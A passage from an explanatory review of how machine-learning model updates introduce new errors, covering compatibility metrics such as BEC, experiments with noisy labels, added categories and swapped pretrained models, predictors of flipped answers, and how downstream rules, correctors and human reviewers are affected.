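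Next they covered about a fifth of the picture in some images of 0s or cars, as a smudge on the lens might. For digits, BEC fell early, but accuracy on 0s held up until most of the 0s had a covered patch. For photographs, BEC changed little until more than 80% of the cars had one. Their explanation is that the old digit model read 0s very well, so any damage to them produced new errors, while the old photograph model was weak on cars, so a little damage mostly affected pictures it already got wrong. If that is right, bad data harm compatibility most where the old model was strongest.

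The third kind of fault was pictures that don't belong to the task. The team removed 0 from the list of digits, then added pictures of 0s labeled 6. Likewise, they removed trucks from the photograph task and added them back labeled "cat", as could happen if someone searched the web for "Cat" and found Caterpillar's vehicles. New errors increased on the digits 2, 5, 6 and 9, although only the 6s had wrong examples. In the team's character-recognition experiment, wrong labels on other characters also hurt recognition of the capital Z. Checking only the categories that received bad data would therefore miss some of the new errors.

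These experiments probably exaggerate how often noise goes unnoticed. The team deliberately concentrated the faults in a few categories, because faults spread over the whole dataset would tend to lower overall accuracy, and then nobody would want the update.

### More categories

Adding categories usually causes more new errors than adding examples. Yan and colleagues' update from 500 to 1,000 ImageNet categories caused new errors on 8.05% of the photographs from the original categories, with a BEC of 66%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* reports similar results with other models. On the original categories of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the error rate rose from 33.3% to 40.4%, with a BEC of 65%. On ImageNet, the error rate rose from 25.6% to 28.4%, with a BEC of 68%.

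The paper explains this by margins. A classifier gives every category a score and chooses the highest. The margin on an item is the score of the true category minus the best score among the others:

$$\text{margin} = z_{true} - \max_{j \neq true} z_j$$

Adding categories can cause new errors by shrinking the margin between the correct category's score and the next highest. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", a margin of 2. If the developer adds the category "lynx" and the photograph scores 4.5 for it, the margin shrinks to 0.5, even with the other scores unchanged. A small shift in training is then enough to make the answer wrong. Training also pushes the categories as far apart as possible, and more categories leave less room between neighbours. A second cause is interference, in which the model may replace features that served the original categories well with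 more general ones that help it tell more categories apart.

Some of these new errors occur because adding categories makes the task harder. The old model couldn't mistake a cat for a lynx because it had no lynx category, so a low BEC after adding categories doesn't by itself mean that training went wrong.

### A different pretrained model

Developers who build on a pretrained model, as most do for text, often update by replacing it with a larger or newer one. Xie and colleagues replaced BERT with four such models and trained each for the same tasks. From their accuracies and NFRs, the BECs are:

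| New model (old model: BERT base) | Grammatical or not | Paraphrase or not | Duplicate question or not | Does one sentence follow from another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, retrained | 79% | 70% | 75% | 78% |
| BERT large | 78% | 52% | 68% | 72% |
| RoBERTa base | 69% | 57% | 77% | 79% |
| ELECTRA base | 63% | 61% | 63% | 69% |
| ALBERT base | 54% | 50% | 59% | 65% |

RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT but used a different pretraining procedure. ELECTRA also used a different pretraining task, and ALBERT has a different internal structure. Xie and colleagues conclude that changing the pretraining task or structure tends to cause more new errors than changing the seed or increasing the size. ALBERT fits that conclusion, with the lowest BEC on every task, but RoBERTa matches or beats the retraining baseline on the last two. The paraphrase column is the least reliable, since each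 model makes only about 40 to 60 errors there. RoBERTa's BEC is lower in that column mainly for a harmless reason, which is that it fixes so many of BERT's errors. Its NFR on paraphrases is 4.7%, barely above the 4.2% from retraining.

Cai and colleagues also found that a larger model gave lower BEC. Moving their voice-assistant models from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large gave a BEC of 75%, compared with 79% to 80% for adding training data, and raised accuracy by only 1.3 points. Among the image classifiers, by contrast, larger networks made fewer new errors than a retrained copy did. One possible reason is that two copies of BERT share everything they learned in pretraining, while two different pretrained models don't. But the iNaturalist models also shared their pretraining, and their corrected BEC was no better than that of networks trained from scratch.

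New versions of whole language models seem to change more. Sheng and Lu studied five ordinary version updates to openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as an extreme case. On 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, 25% to 29% of the old version's correct answers became wrong in the five ordinary updates. BEC was still 78% to 89%, but mostly because the old versions failed on 58% to 72% of the questions. The corrected BEC was only 48% to 60%, below every retraining baseline above. The study has no retraining baseline, and models that often guess would change many answers anyway, so the updates may not have caused all of these changes.

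### Items that come and go during training

Training goes through the examples many times, and each full pass is an epoch. Researchers count a forgetting event when a model classifies an example correctly after one epoch and incorrectly after the next. Earlier work found that unusual and mislabelled examples have the most forgetting events.

Srivastava and colleagues counted forgetting events on a separate set of credit-risk examples and compared the counts with the outcome of retraining. In one of the two models, items that both models got right at the end of training averaged 0.56 forgetting events, items that both got wrong averaged 0.91, and new errors averaged 1.77. They report the same pattern for deep networks.

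This suggests that the errors from retraining fall on items so close to the border between two categories that the model's answer keeps switching during training. Whether the final answer is right depends on when training stops. The seed affects which of these items are wrong at that point much more than how many are wrong. This would explain both the stable accuracy and the limited pool of about 800 fragile items. Counting forgetting events requires testing the model after every epoch, whereas comparing two finished models takes one pass over the test set and finds many of the same items.

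When faulty data or new categories move the classifier's decision boundary, the new errors tend to share a category or topic, so looking at them together can reveal the cause.

### Looking for the group behind the errors

The natural way to find causes is to list the new errors, label each with whatever is known about it, and compare each group's share with its share in the retraining baseline. Srivastava and colleagues showed the value of this with BERT, which they trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, first on 400 reviews and then on 1,600. In the larger set they reversed some of the labels on reviews that contained the word "comedy", as might happen if a program that collects star ratings started misreading them after a comedy site changed its page layout.

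When the chance of a reversed label was between 40% and 47%, the new model was more accurate than the old one on both positive and negative reviews, but less accurate on comedies. Someone who checked accuracy separately for the two classes would have approved the update. The problem was visible in the list of new errors, where the share of comedies was 59.5% at the highest of these noise levels, compared with 20% without noise. The test set had only 400 reviews, so these shares are probably based on a few dozen errors at most.

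Srivastava and colleagues conclude that monitoring accuracy by class isn't enough, and that a developer can't know in advance which other groups to monitor. With a list of new errors, the developer doesn't have to choose groups beforehand, but someone still has to notice what the errors have in common. It's easier to notice that many of them involve comedy than that many have a similar sentence length.

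On the three most unbalanced datasets that Prastalo and Jablonka used, churn was two to four times as high for items of the rarer class as for the others, so rare classes are worth checking.

Another approach is to write test items for each skill that matters. Xie and colleagues generated 500 sentence pairs for each of ten skills, such as recognising that a sentence keeps its meaning when a synonym replaces one of its words. They updated a paraphrase classifier from BERT base to BERT large. The new model failed on 90% of one of the tests about active and passive sentences, where the old model had made almost no errors, and on 42% of the synonym test, where the old model had made none.

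Some of these errors are due to the random seed used in training rather than to BERT large. When Xie and colleagues repeated the training with five seeds, the average failure rate on the synonym test was 77%, with a standard deviation of 26 points. On another vocabulary test, the failure rate was 14% for the first seed and averaged 60% across all five. They observe that a model tends to pass or fail nearly a whole test at once, so a model retrained with a new seed can gain or lose an entire skill. Developers should therefore check that a cluster of new errors appears with more than one seed before attributing it to a change in the data or the design.

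### Predicting new errors one by one

A developer who could tell which answers were likely to be new errors could send them to a person for review or back to the old model. Low confidence is only a partial guide. In the credit-risk experiment, Srivastava and colleagues found that new errors were most common where a model's probability was near 50%, but in some cases one of the two models had given a very confident prediction. Yan and colleagues estimated uncertainty from how much the predictions of a group of ResNet-18s differed. New errors had relatively high uncertainty, but so did many other photographs, and no cut-off cleanly separated the new errors from the rest.

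Sheng and Lu made the most systematic attempt, using the six updates described above and six benchmarks: two multiple-choice exams, two sets of maths problems and two sets of programming tasks. Some of the signals they tested use a single version, such as the probability it gives to its own answer. Others compare the old and new versions. Likelihood drift is the difference between the probabilities that the two versions give to the same written answer. Representation drift measures how much the model's internal numbers for the same text have changed.

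They measured performance by AUROC, which here is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen new error as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect signal gives 1. They first fitted a simple predictor that used only the new version's confidence, then added one other signal at a time, always testing on items not used for fitting. This shows whether a signal adds information beyond confidence.

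On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 in the five ordinary updates, and the other predictive signals seldom added much. On MATH, the harder set of maths problems, confidence reached only 0.57 to 0.68. Adding likelihood drift raised that by 0.055 to 0.079 for three updates and made almost no difference for the other two. Likelihood drift helped more often than not on programming tasks, but on HumanEval, the smaller set, its effect ranged from a loss of 0.11 to a gain of 0.22. Those numbers are very uncertain because HumanEval has so few new errors per update. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

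In Sheng and Lu's study, the change in the probabilities of the multiple-choice options had an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 on MMLU-Pro, but this greatly overstates how useful the signal is. The test included only questions that the old version had answered correctly, so any change of answer was a new error. The signal detected that the answer had changed, which anyone can see by comparing the two answers. Sheng and Lu left it out of their main comparison for this reason.

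The restriction to the old version's correct answers also matters for confidence, because in real use nobody knows which answers are correct. When Sheng and Lu dropped this restriction, the AUROC of confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because low confidence signals errors in general and the two versions share most of their errors on this exam. The AUROC of likelihood drift sometimes fell less. On one set of programming tasks, it fell only from 0.80 to 0.76 for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5.

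Low confidence from the old version predicted new errors fairly well on MMLU-Pro (AUROC 0.74 to 0.84), but hardly better than guessing on the smaller programming set. In the extreme case, Llama 2 to Llama 3, the AUROC on MMLU-Pro was 0.30, so new errors tended to fall on questions where the old version had been more confident.

Anyone who can retrain the model can also check where the retrained version disagrees with the original. Prastalo and Jablonka trained a second model on a redrawn training set and ranked the items by whether the two disagreed. The top 30% of this ranking contained 48% to 83% of all the changes across their ten retrainings, depending on the dataset. (Their introduction gives 58% to 100% for a single extra retraining, but according to the detailed results, those figures require all ten.) On every dataset, disagreement between retrained models ranked the items better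 than one model's uncertainty did, though on some by only a point. Disagreement flags items that are likely to change in either direction, so some of the changes will be improvements. It also detects only fragility that comes from chance and sampling. For example, comparing retrained copies of the old film-review model would not reveal that the next dataset has faulty labels on comedies.

### Separating real changes from random answers

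Sheng and Lu always chose the language model's most likely next word, which keeps random word choice from affecting the test but also hides how close each answer was. If a new version's chance of answering correctly drops from 95% to 55%, such a test may show no change, while a drop from 51% to 49% may appear as a new error.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to each version ten times, with random choice of words, for the updates from Llama 3 to 3.1 and from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. To decide which questions had really changed, Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error:

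$$\text{RCI} = \frac{p_{new} - p_{old}}{S_{diff}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the ten answers that were right, and $S_{diff}$ is the typical size of a difference due to measurement error alone. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. For Qwen, 15.3% of the questions reliably improved and 12.7% reliably got worse, while average accuracy rose by 2.8 points. The losses also clustered by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, economics and psychology, whereas Qwen3 got worse only at law.

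For Llama, Cacioli compared this with a single run that always took the most likely word. The single run missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes, or 42%. Of the 329 changes that it did show, 83, or 25%, were not reliable. (The paper describes these as a quarter of the unchanged questions, but they are a quarter of the changes that the single run flagged.)

However, the index is too lenient for this purpose. Cacioli used one value of $S_{diff}$ for all questions in an update, and with the published values a difference of two right answers out of ten counts as reliable. If both versions answer a question correctly half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least that much in about half of cases, although nothing has changed. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two small counts, a question with ten right answers would have to fall to five. Cacioli considers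 the method conservative because setting the threshold separately for easy and hard questions turned up even more changes, but this doesn't answer the objection. Cacioli also shuffled the version labels as a check and found that chance could account for the number of questions on which Qwen3 got worse. For Llama, the paper gives two incompatible totals of changed questions, 426 and 591. The 42% and 25% are therefore rough figures, though the point about single runs still holds.

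For BEC there is no need to classify every question. If $p_{old}$ and $p_{new}$ are the chances that the two versions answer a question correctly, and each answers it once and independently, the BEC to expect is approximately

$$\frac{\sum (1 - p_{old})(1 - p_{new})}{\sum (1 - p_{new})}$$

where the sums run over all questions. Using the old version's chances in both places gives the score of an update that changes nothing. Suppose that a model always gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, always gets 300 wrong, and gets the remaining 100 right half the time. In one run it makes about 350 errors, of which a second run repeats about 325, so the model has a BEC of only 93% with itself. A developer can measure this without any formula by running the old model twice and treating the second run as the new model.

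## How new errors get past rules, correction models and human reviewers

A new error does harm only if it gets past the checks between the classifier and the final decision. When developers replace a classifier, they often leave everything downstream unchanged, so rules and thresholds keep their settings, correction models still rely on what they learned from the old model's output, and reviewers keep their habits. (Downstream models retrained after the update need a separate test.) Whether these checks still work depends on what triggers them, which may be a particular answer, low confidence, a particular kind of input, or a reviewer's memory of where the classifier used to go wrong.

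### Rules and thresholds

Suppose a pharmacy scans prescriptions with a character classifier that often reads the letter l as the digit 1. The staff have listed the usual misreadings, and a program corrects them, replacing "amoxici11in" with "amoxicillin", for example. The pharmacy then installs a better classifier, which reads every l correctly but sometimes reads c as e. "Amoxieillin" isn't on the list, so it goes through uncorrected. The old entries do no harm, because the misreadings they match no longer occur.

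A confidence threshold catches an error only when the classifier is unsure of its answer. Suppose a bank uses a classifier to read handwritten amounts on cheques and sends every reading with a confidence below 90% to a clerk, who always reads the amount correctly. Out of 1,000 cheques, the old model misreads 100. The clerk sees 200 cheques, including 80 of the misread ones, so 20 errors get through. The new model misreads only 50, but it is more confident about everything, including its mistakes. The clerk now sees 60 cheques, including 15 of the misread ones, so 35 errors get through. Even if the old model also misread all 50 of those cheques, which would make BEC 100%, the bank would process nearly twice as many wrong amounts as before.

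Srivastava and colleagues point out that people and programs may rely most on answers the old model got right with high confidence. They are therefore unlikely to double-check when the new model gets one of these items wrong.

### A model that corrects the classifier

Some teams train a second model, a corrector, to change the classifier's answer where the classifier tends to be wrong. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) describes the risks of this arrangement. Technical debt is programmers' term for the extra work that shortcuts cause later. The shortcut here is to adapt an existing model to a slightly different problem by training a small correction on top of it instead of building a new model. Other teams may then train further corrections on top of that one, creating a correction cascade.

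In a worked example, an old model makes 100 errors per 1,000 items. A corrector fixes 50 of them but makes 5 correct answers wrong, which leaves 55 errors. A new model then replaces the old one. It makes only 70 errors, but it shares just 20 of them with the old model, so BEC is 29%. Without retraining, the corrector fixes 15 of the new model's errors and makes 30 correct answers wrong, which leaves 85 errors.

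| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before correction | 100 | 70 |
| Errors the corrector repairs | 50 | 15 |
| Right answers the corrector spoils | 5 | 30 |
| Errors after correction | 55 | 85 |

The classifier's accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, while the accuracy of the whole system falls from 94.5% to 91.5%. The change in the final number of errors has three parts:

$$\underbrace{(70 - 100)}_{\text{better classifier}} + \underbrace{(50 - 15)}_{\text{lost repairs}} + \underbrace{(30 - 5)}_{\text{more spoiled answers}} = +30$$

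The lost repairs are the damage that BEC is meant to warn about. The corrector learned from the old model's mistakes and cannot fix the 50 new ones. The spoiled answers have a different cause. Suppose the 15 repairs are all on shared errors. The corrector used to repair 35 other errors, which the new model no longer makes. If the corrector still changes 25 of those now-correct answers, and spoils the same 5 answers as before, it spoils 30 in total.

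Switching the corrector off would reduce the errors to 70, the number the new model makes alone, but the company had only 55 before the update. Keeping the old model without the corrector would give 100. Unless the company builds a new corrector, any change it makes will leave it with more errors than it had before the update. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock. To avoid it, they suggest either giving the original model extra inputs that distinguish the special cases, so that it learns the corrections itself, or accepting the extra work of a separate model for the second problem. Their paper draws on experience at Google and gives no measurements of how often deadlocks occur or how much harm they do.

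They also warn that a developer may not know who depends on the model. Its predictions often end up in log files, where engineers under deadline pressure find them a convenient input for other systems. The developer of the old classifier in the example may therefore see only the improvement from 100 errors to 70, while another team's errors rise from 55 to 85.

Combining several models by vote is also a form of compensation, because each model's errors are outvoted as long as the others get those items right. Sculley and colleagues note that improving one model can make the combination worse if its remaining errors overlap more with those of the others. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong on a different 10% of them. The majority is then always right. If the first model's replacement is wrong on only 5% of the questions, but the second model is wrong on those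 too, the majority is wrong on 5%. All the replacement's errors are new, but the vote would still be perfect if they fell on questions that both other models get right.

### When fixing an old error does the damage

The spoiled answers in the corrector example don't depend on new errors, so they can occur even when BEC is 100%. Suppose the old model is the same, but a cruder corrector changes the same 55 answers whatever the classifier predicts. The new model again makes 70 errors, but the old model made all of them too, so the new model has fixed 30 errors and introduced none.

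If the corrector used to repair all 30 of those errors, it now turns 30 right answers into wrong ones and has only 20 errors left to repair. The final error count is 70 − 20 + 35 = 85, the same as with a BEC of 29%. If the new model has instead fixed 30 errors that the corrector did not repair, the count is 70 − 50 + 5 = 25. If the fixes are split evenly between the two groups, the count is 55, the same as before the update. All three updates have the same accuracy, BEC and BTC.

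A hand-written rule can fail in the same way. Suppose one camera at the sorting office is mounted upside down, so the old classifier reads every 6 from that camera as a 9 and every 9 as a 6. The engineers add a rule that swaps the two digits on every letter that passes the camera. The office then gets a new classifier whose training data included upside-down digits. It reads the 6s and 9s from that camera correctly and is otherwise identical to the old one. BEC and BTC are both 100% and accuracy has gone up, but the rule now makes every 6 and 9 from that camera wrong.

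The street-name check in the same office wouldn't have this problem, because it compares the reading with other evidence and lets a correct one pass. The pharmacy's list is also safe, because it acts only when a known misreading appears. The swap rule is dangerous because it acts on the camera's number, which stays the same when the classifier improves. A corrector that uses the original input can also change correct readings, and with less warning, since nobody wrote down when it should act.

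This also happens with numbers rather than labels. Sculley and colleagues describe a model trained on a miscalibrated signal, one whose values are systematically off, that has learned to compensate for the error. If another team corrects the signal without announcing it, the model keeps compensating. Suppose a fraud detector's risk scores have always been twice as high as they should be, and the program that uses them has in effect learned to halve them. Once the scores are corrected, the program will treat every customer as half as risky as they are.

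Counting the cases that the new classifier fixed but a downstream component still changes would reveal this kind of harm. The four-cell comparison of the two models doesn't include this count because it covers only the classifiers.

### The receipt-fraud simulation

Srivastava and colleagues illustrated downstream harm with the example of a company that checks expense receipts for fraud. A character-recognition program reads each receipt, and the finance department compares the company names with a list of known fakes, such as "G00gle llc." with zeros or "Nlke" with an l instead of an i. The program's developers then retrain it on a much larger set of images. Web users labelled these images while rushing through CAPTCHAs, tests that ask them to type distorted characters, and some mixed up characters that look alike.

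The team simulated this with the character-recognition update described earlier, in which accuracy rose from 64% to 77% with a BTC of 89% and a BEC of 71%. The swapped labels were those of i and l and of the letter o and the digit 0. Corrected for chance, the BEC is only about 55%, lower than for any of the retrained models in the earlier table. The new errors were also heavily concentrated:

| Character | Old model's accuracy | New model's accuracy | Share of all new errors |
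|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 89% | 10% | 19% |
| Lower-case l | 77% | 17% | 16% |
| Capital Z | 79% | 21% | 13% |

These three characters make up nearly half of the new errors, although no one had swapped any labels for Z. For the digit 0 alone, both scores would have been alarmingly low. The old model read 89% of zeros correctly and the new one reads only 10%, so the new model preserved at most 10 of every 89 correct answers, a BTC of at most 11%. The new model misreads 90% of zeros and the old one misread only 11%, so BEC is at most 12%.

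To estimate what this does to the fraud check, Srivastava and colleagues assumed that the filter misses a fake name if the program misreads even one of its characters, and that misreadings are independent:

$$\text{Error(word)} = 1 - \prod_{i} \text{Accuracy}(c_i)$$

where the product runs over the characters $c_i$ of the word. They report these chances of missing each name:

| Name on the list | Imitates | Missed with old model | Missed with new model |
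|---|---|---|---|
| Nlke | Nike | 55% | 86.4% |
| G00gle | Google | 85.3% | 99.01% |
| ZUP | 7up | 49% | 84.6% |

The new figure for "G00gle" doesn't follow from the character accuracies. The new model reads a zero correctly 10% of the time and an l 17% of the time. Even if it never misread the other three letters, it would get the whole word right in 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.17% of cases, so the filter would miss at least 99.8% of these fakes. The two zeros alone give a miss rate of about 99%, close to the published 99.01%, so the calculation may have left out the l. With the l included, the filter would catch at most 1 fake in about 590, rather than 1 in 100.

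The assumption of independence probably matters more. Both zeros in a name usually have the same font and print quality, so a program that misreads one is likely to misread the other. If the new model always got both right or both wrong, it would read both correctly in 10% of cases instead of 1%. The filter would then miss at least 90% of the fakes, compared with 99.8%.

The team calculated these figures from character accuracies and didn't build a fraud detector or run one on receipts. The figures cover only missed fakes, but a program that confuses o and 0 might also read real Google receipts as "G00gle" and flag them as fraud. The old model is also an odd starting point, since a finance department wouldn't have come to rely on a filter that misses 85% of the "G00gle" receipts. The team grant that better classifiers exist but expect the same problem with them.

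The simulation doesn't test the claim behind BEC, that downstream components have learned to suppress the old errors. The fraud list suppresses no errors. It works only when the classifier reads a fake name correctly, so a misread zero does the same harm whether or not the old model also misread it. The finance department needs to know the classifier's accuracy on the characters in its list, and anyone who monitored accuracy by character would have noticed the problem. A test of the claim would need a component that repairs the old model's misreadings, such as the pharmacy's list.

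An update could disable the fraud list even without bad labels. Srivastava and colleagues mention a recognition program that starts to consider how likely each word is. It would correct many real misreadings but also turn "G00gle" into "Google", because the fake name is an unlikely word.

### People who have learned when to overrule

A person who has worked with a classifier for a while can compensate for its errors without a written rule, by following its advice on some cases and ignoring it on others. Bansal and colleagues tested how an update affects this skill in the experiment behind their 2019 papers. They hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play a game in which an AI called Marvin helps them sort boxes as defective or not.

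In each of the game's 150 rounds, the player sees a box with visible features such as colour, shape and size, along with Marvin's recommendation. The player can accept the recommendation or press "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents. The true labels are random, so players can't learn to judge the boxes themselves. But Marvin's errors follow a rule, for example that Marvin is wrong about blue squares, and players can learn it because the game shows the result after every round.

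Marvin is right 80% of the time at first, so accepting everything earns an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per round, the same as always computing. Only players who learn when to overrule him make money. After 75 rounds, his accuracy rises to 85% for all three groups of players. For one group, the rule for his errors stays the same. For another, the rule becomes narrower, so he makes no new errors. He might now be wrong only about small blue squares, for example. For the third group, a new rule of the same complexity produces new errors.

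Compatible updates raised the players' scores. The incompatible update made Marvin more accurate but lowered scores below those of players whose Marvin had stayed at 80% accuracy. The drop came right after the update, while players were relearning the rule, and their scores then levelled off again.

The payoffs show why the update could do so much damage. These are the average earnings per round in cents, calculated for three kinds of player:

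| Player | Before the update | After it, no new errors | After it, only new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Keeps to the old rule | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Knows the current rule perfectly | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Players who keep to the old rule gain nothing from the errors Marvin no longer makes, because they press "compute" on those boxes anyway. But every new error falls on a box where they trust Marvin. Even a player who learned the new rule at once would earn only 0.2 cents more per round than before, or 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Accepting a single new error costs 16 cents, which is more than that entire gain.

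The experiment demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but in conditions that favour it. Bansal and colleagues set the penalty for a mistake at four times the reward to imitate high-stakes decisions. Marvin's errors follow a short rule about visible features, whereas a real classifier's errors are much harder to predict. The workshop paper reports that players found it harder to learn longer rules and rules with random exceptions. People who can't learn where a classifier fails have no habits that an update could disrupt, and in the game they would benefit from the update's higher accuracy.

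Other conditions make the game easier than real work. Players find out within seconds whether Marvin was right, while a doctor may wait a month to learn whether a patient came back to hospital. Players can also choose an option that is always right instead of taking Marvin's advice. The game gives no evidence about which of the two compatibility scores is better, because accuracy is fixed at 80% before the update and 85% after it, so each score determines the other. Both are 100% when there are no new errors, and when all the updated model's errors are new, BEC is 0 and BTC is 81%.

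### Whether people notice an update, and what they do then

Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, describe two ways in which an update can hurt a person. Their example is a doctor who specialises in moles on the face and uses a program to predict which ones are cancerous. An update raises the program's accuracy from 70% to 90% for moles in general but lowers it to 60% for moles on the face. The doctor may notice this, stop trusting the program and lose the benefit of its advice. Or the doctor may not notice and keep following advice that has become worse. The example also shows why a score for all users can mislead, since the doctor sees few of the moles on which the program has improved. (Martinez and colleagues didn't test the example on doctors; their experiments compare ways of training a model for a particular user.)

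People may often fail to notice that a model has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 online participants to identify people in photographs from the American Civil War. A face-recognition model suggested possible matches for each photograph, and participants decided which showed the same person. Over eight searches, the website switched at random between Microsoft models from 2017 and 2021 without telling anyone. The newer model found 76% of the correct matches in a benchmark, compared with 54% for the older one, and returned about 20 results per search instead of 378.

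After every search but the first, participants had to say whether the model was the same as in the previous search. They were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. When the model had changed, 57% said it had, but so did 62% when it hadn't. This looks more like a general tendency to answer "different", though Mohanty and colleagues interpret it as people being better at noticing a change than at noticing that nothing changed. Seeing the number of results for both searches didn't significantly help participants tell the models apart.

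Participants nonetheless acted differently with the newer model. They spent 17 seconds less on each search, and the odds that they would declare two photographs a match were 46% higher. They found 63% of the available correct matches, up from 56%, while the proportion of their declared matches that were correct stayed at about 81%. The team call the improvement minimal, but these figures count only matches that the model returned, and the newer model returned more of them. Multiplying the share of correct matches that each model returned by the share of those that participants found suggests a substantial overall gain, from roughly 30% of all correct matches with the older model to 48% with the newer one.

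This suggests that people who aren't told about an update may not realise they have anything to relearn. It didn't test whether people compensate for a model's weaknesses, since nobody could learn one model's weaknesses in eight searches with two models mixed at random.

In a smaller part of the study, ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such photographs, spent two weeks with a button that switched between the two models. Each investigated ten photographs. They preferred the newer model for 54 of the 100 photographs, the older one for 27, and both for 19. One user reported a match that the older model had ranked second and the newer one didn't show at all, which is effectively a new error. The users' explanations of how the models differed contradicted each other. Some thought the newer model was better at details such as eyes and ears, while another thought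 the older one used a wider range of features. If users form such different ideas of the same update, they probably won't adapt to its errors in the same way.

Martinez and colleagues' other worry, that people who notice an error will stop listening to the AI, has only indirect support. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated how likely something was and could revise their answer after an AI recommendation. Sometimes the AI disagreed with a participant who was almost certain and who then barely changed their answer, presumably because the AI seemed plainly wrong. On the next task, participants revised their answer in only 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. Adjusting for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations reduced this gap to 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The people who had these experiences seem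 mostly to have been ones who seldom followed the AI anyway.

The number of errors has a clearer effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants who saw an AI tool make one, three or five errors then bid an average of 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively, to use it. Bids differed by only a cent or two depending on whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks. Neither experiment included an update, so neither shows how people react when a model fails on something it used to get right. If people respond mostly to the number of errors, a more accurate model should gain their trust even when its errors are new.

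What people say about an update doesn't reliably predict how they will use it. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) separated the effect of a model's recommendations from that of the reasons it gave. Participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous in one experiment and whether borrowers would default in another. In the mushroom experiment, they did 15 tasks with one model, were told it had been updated, and did 15 more. Everyone got the same recommendations throughout, but after the update the model highlighted different features as its reasons, with the size of the change varying by group. Participants noticed the change, but the study found no reliable evidence that it affected how often they followed the advice.

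Their stated trust did change in the loan experiment, where most people have some idea of what matters. It rose when the new reasons agreed better with common knowledge and fell when they agreed less, even though the recommendations stayed the same. A developer who surveyed users after such an update might conclude that it had gone well or badly without learning anything about the model's errors. The mushroom experiment can't show how people adapt to new errors, because participants never found out whether the model's answers were right.

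People also tend to assume that an update is an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 participants trained a simple game-playing agent to collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. They corrected the agent's moves, and the program then proposed a new version that fitted the corrections better. In a group where the program adopted every update automatically, only 65% of the updates improved the agent's average score across 18 different boards.

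In the other groups, participants watched the old and new versions play side by side and chose which to keep. Although the researchers had told everyone that an update could make the agent worse, participants who watched both versions on the board they had just corrected rejected only 42% of the harmful updates. With a board chosen to make the difference in scores as large as possible, participants rejected about 73% of the harmful updates and also judged the helpful ones slightly more accurately. A game-playing agent isn't a classifier, and each participant judged only five updates. But replaying the board they had just corrected is much like trying a new classifier on the cases that prompted the update, where it is most likely to look better.

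## Testing the whole pipeline when its parts are learned models

If a downstream component is itself a learned model, the developer can retrain it on the new classifier's output. The component can then learn the new errors, and retraining breaks up a correction cascade in which each model compensates for outdated mistakes. But a better component can make the final result worse even after the developer retrains everything downstream. The developer has to test the whole pipeline to detect this, because the component's own test scores don't measure the final result.

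### Simulating a better component

Developers can estimate how a better component would affect the pipeline before they build it, by having people do its job. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, tried this on a system that captions photographs in three steps. A detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model writes 500 likely captions from those words alone, and a reranker compares the captions with the picture and picks one.

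Online workers first judged the system's captions for 1,000 photographs and found 57.8% satisfactory. In other tasks, workers then corrected one component's output. They added or removed words in the detector's list, deleted captions that were clumsy or made no sense, or chose the best of the reranker's top ten. The rest of the system ran on the corrected output, and workers judged the resulting captions. The most expensive version, with all corrections, cost $1,850.

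| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Contrary to the system designers' expectation, a better detector did not help more than a better reranker. Correcting the activities didn't help either. The drop of 0.7 points is only seven photographs and may be chance, but individual cases show how a correction can do harm. In one, the detector had wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. With the corrected list, the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a worse caption, about a person.

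People who correct a word list introduce few errors of their own, so this is another case in which fixing an old error caused the damage.

Nushi and colleagues also report that the detector corrections slightly lowered the ratings of captions that had been satisfactory before. Part of that drop is probably regression to the mean, because they selected these captions for their high first ratings, and captions selected that way tend to get lower second ratings even if nothing has changed.

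The method has two limits for judging an update. It simulates a nearly perfect component, whereas a real replacement fixes some errors and adds others. Nushi and colleagues suggest applying only some of the corrections to imitate an imperfect component. The method also leaves the later components unchanged, so it can't show how much retraining them would recover.

### Improvements that defeat themselves

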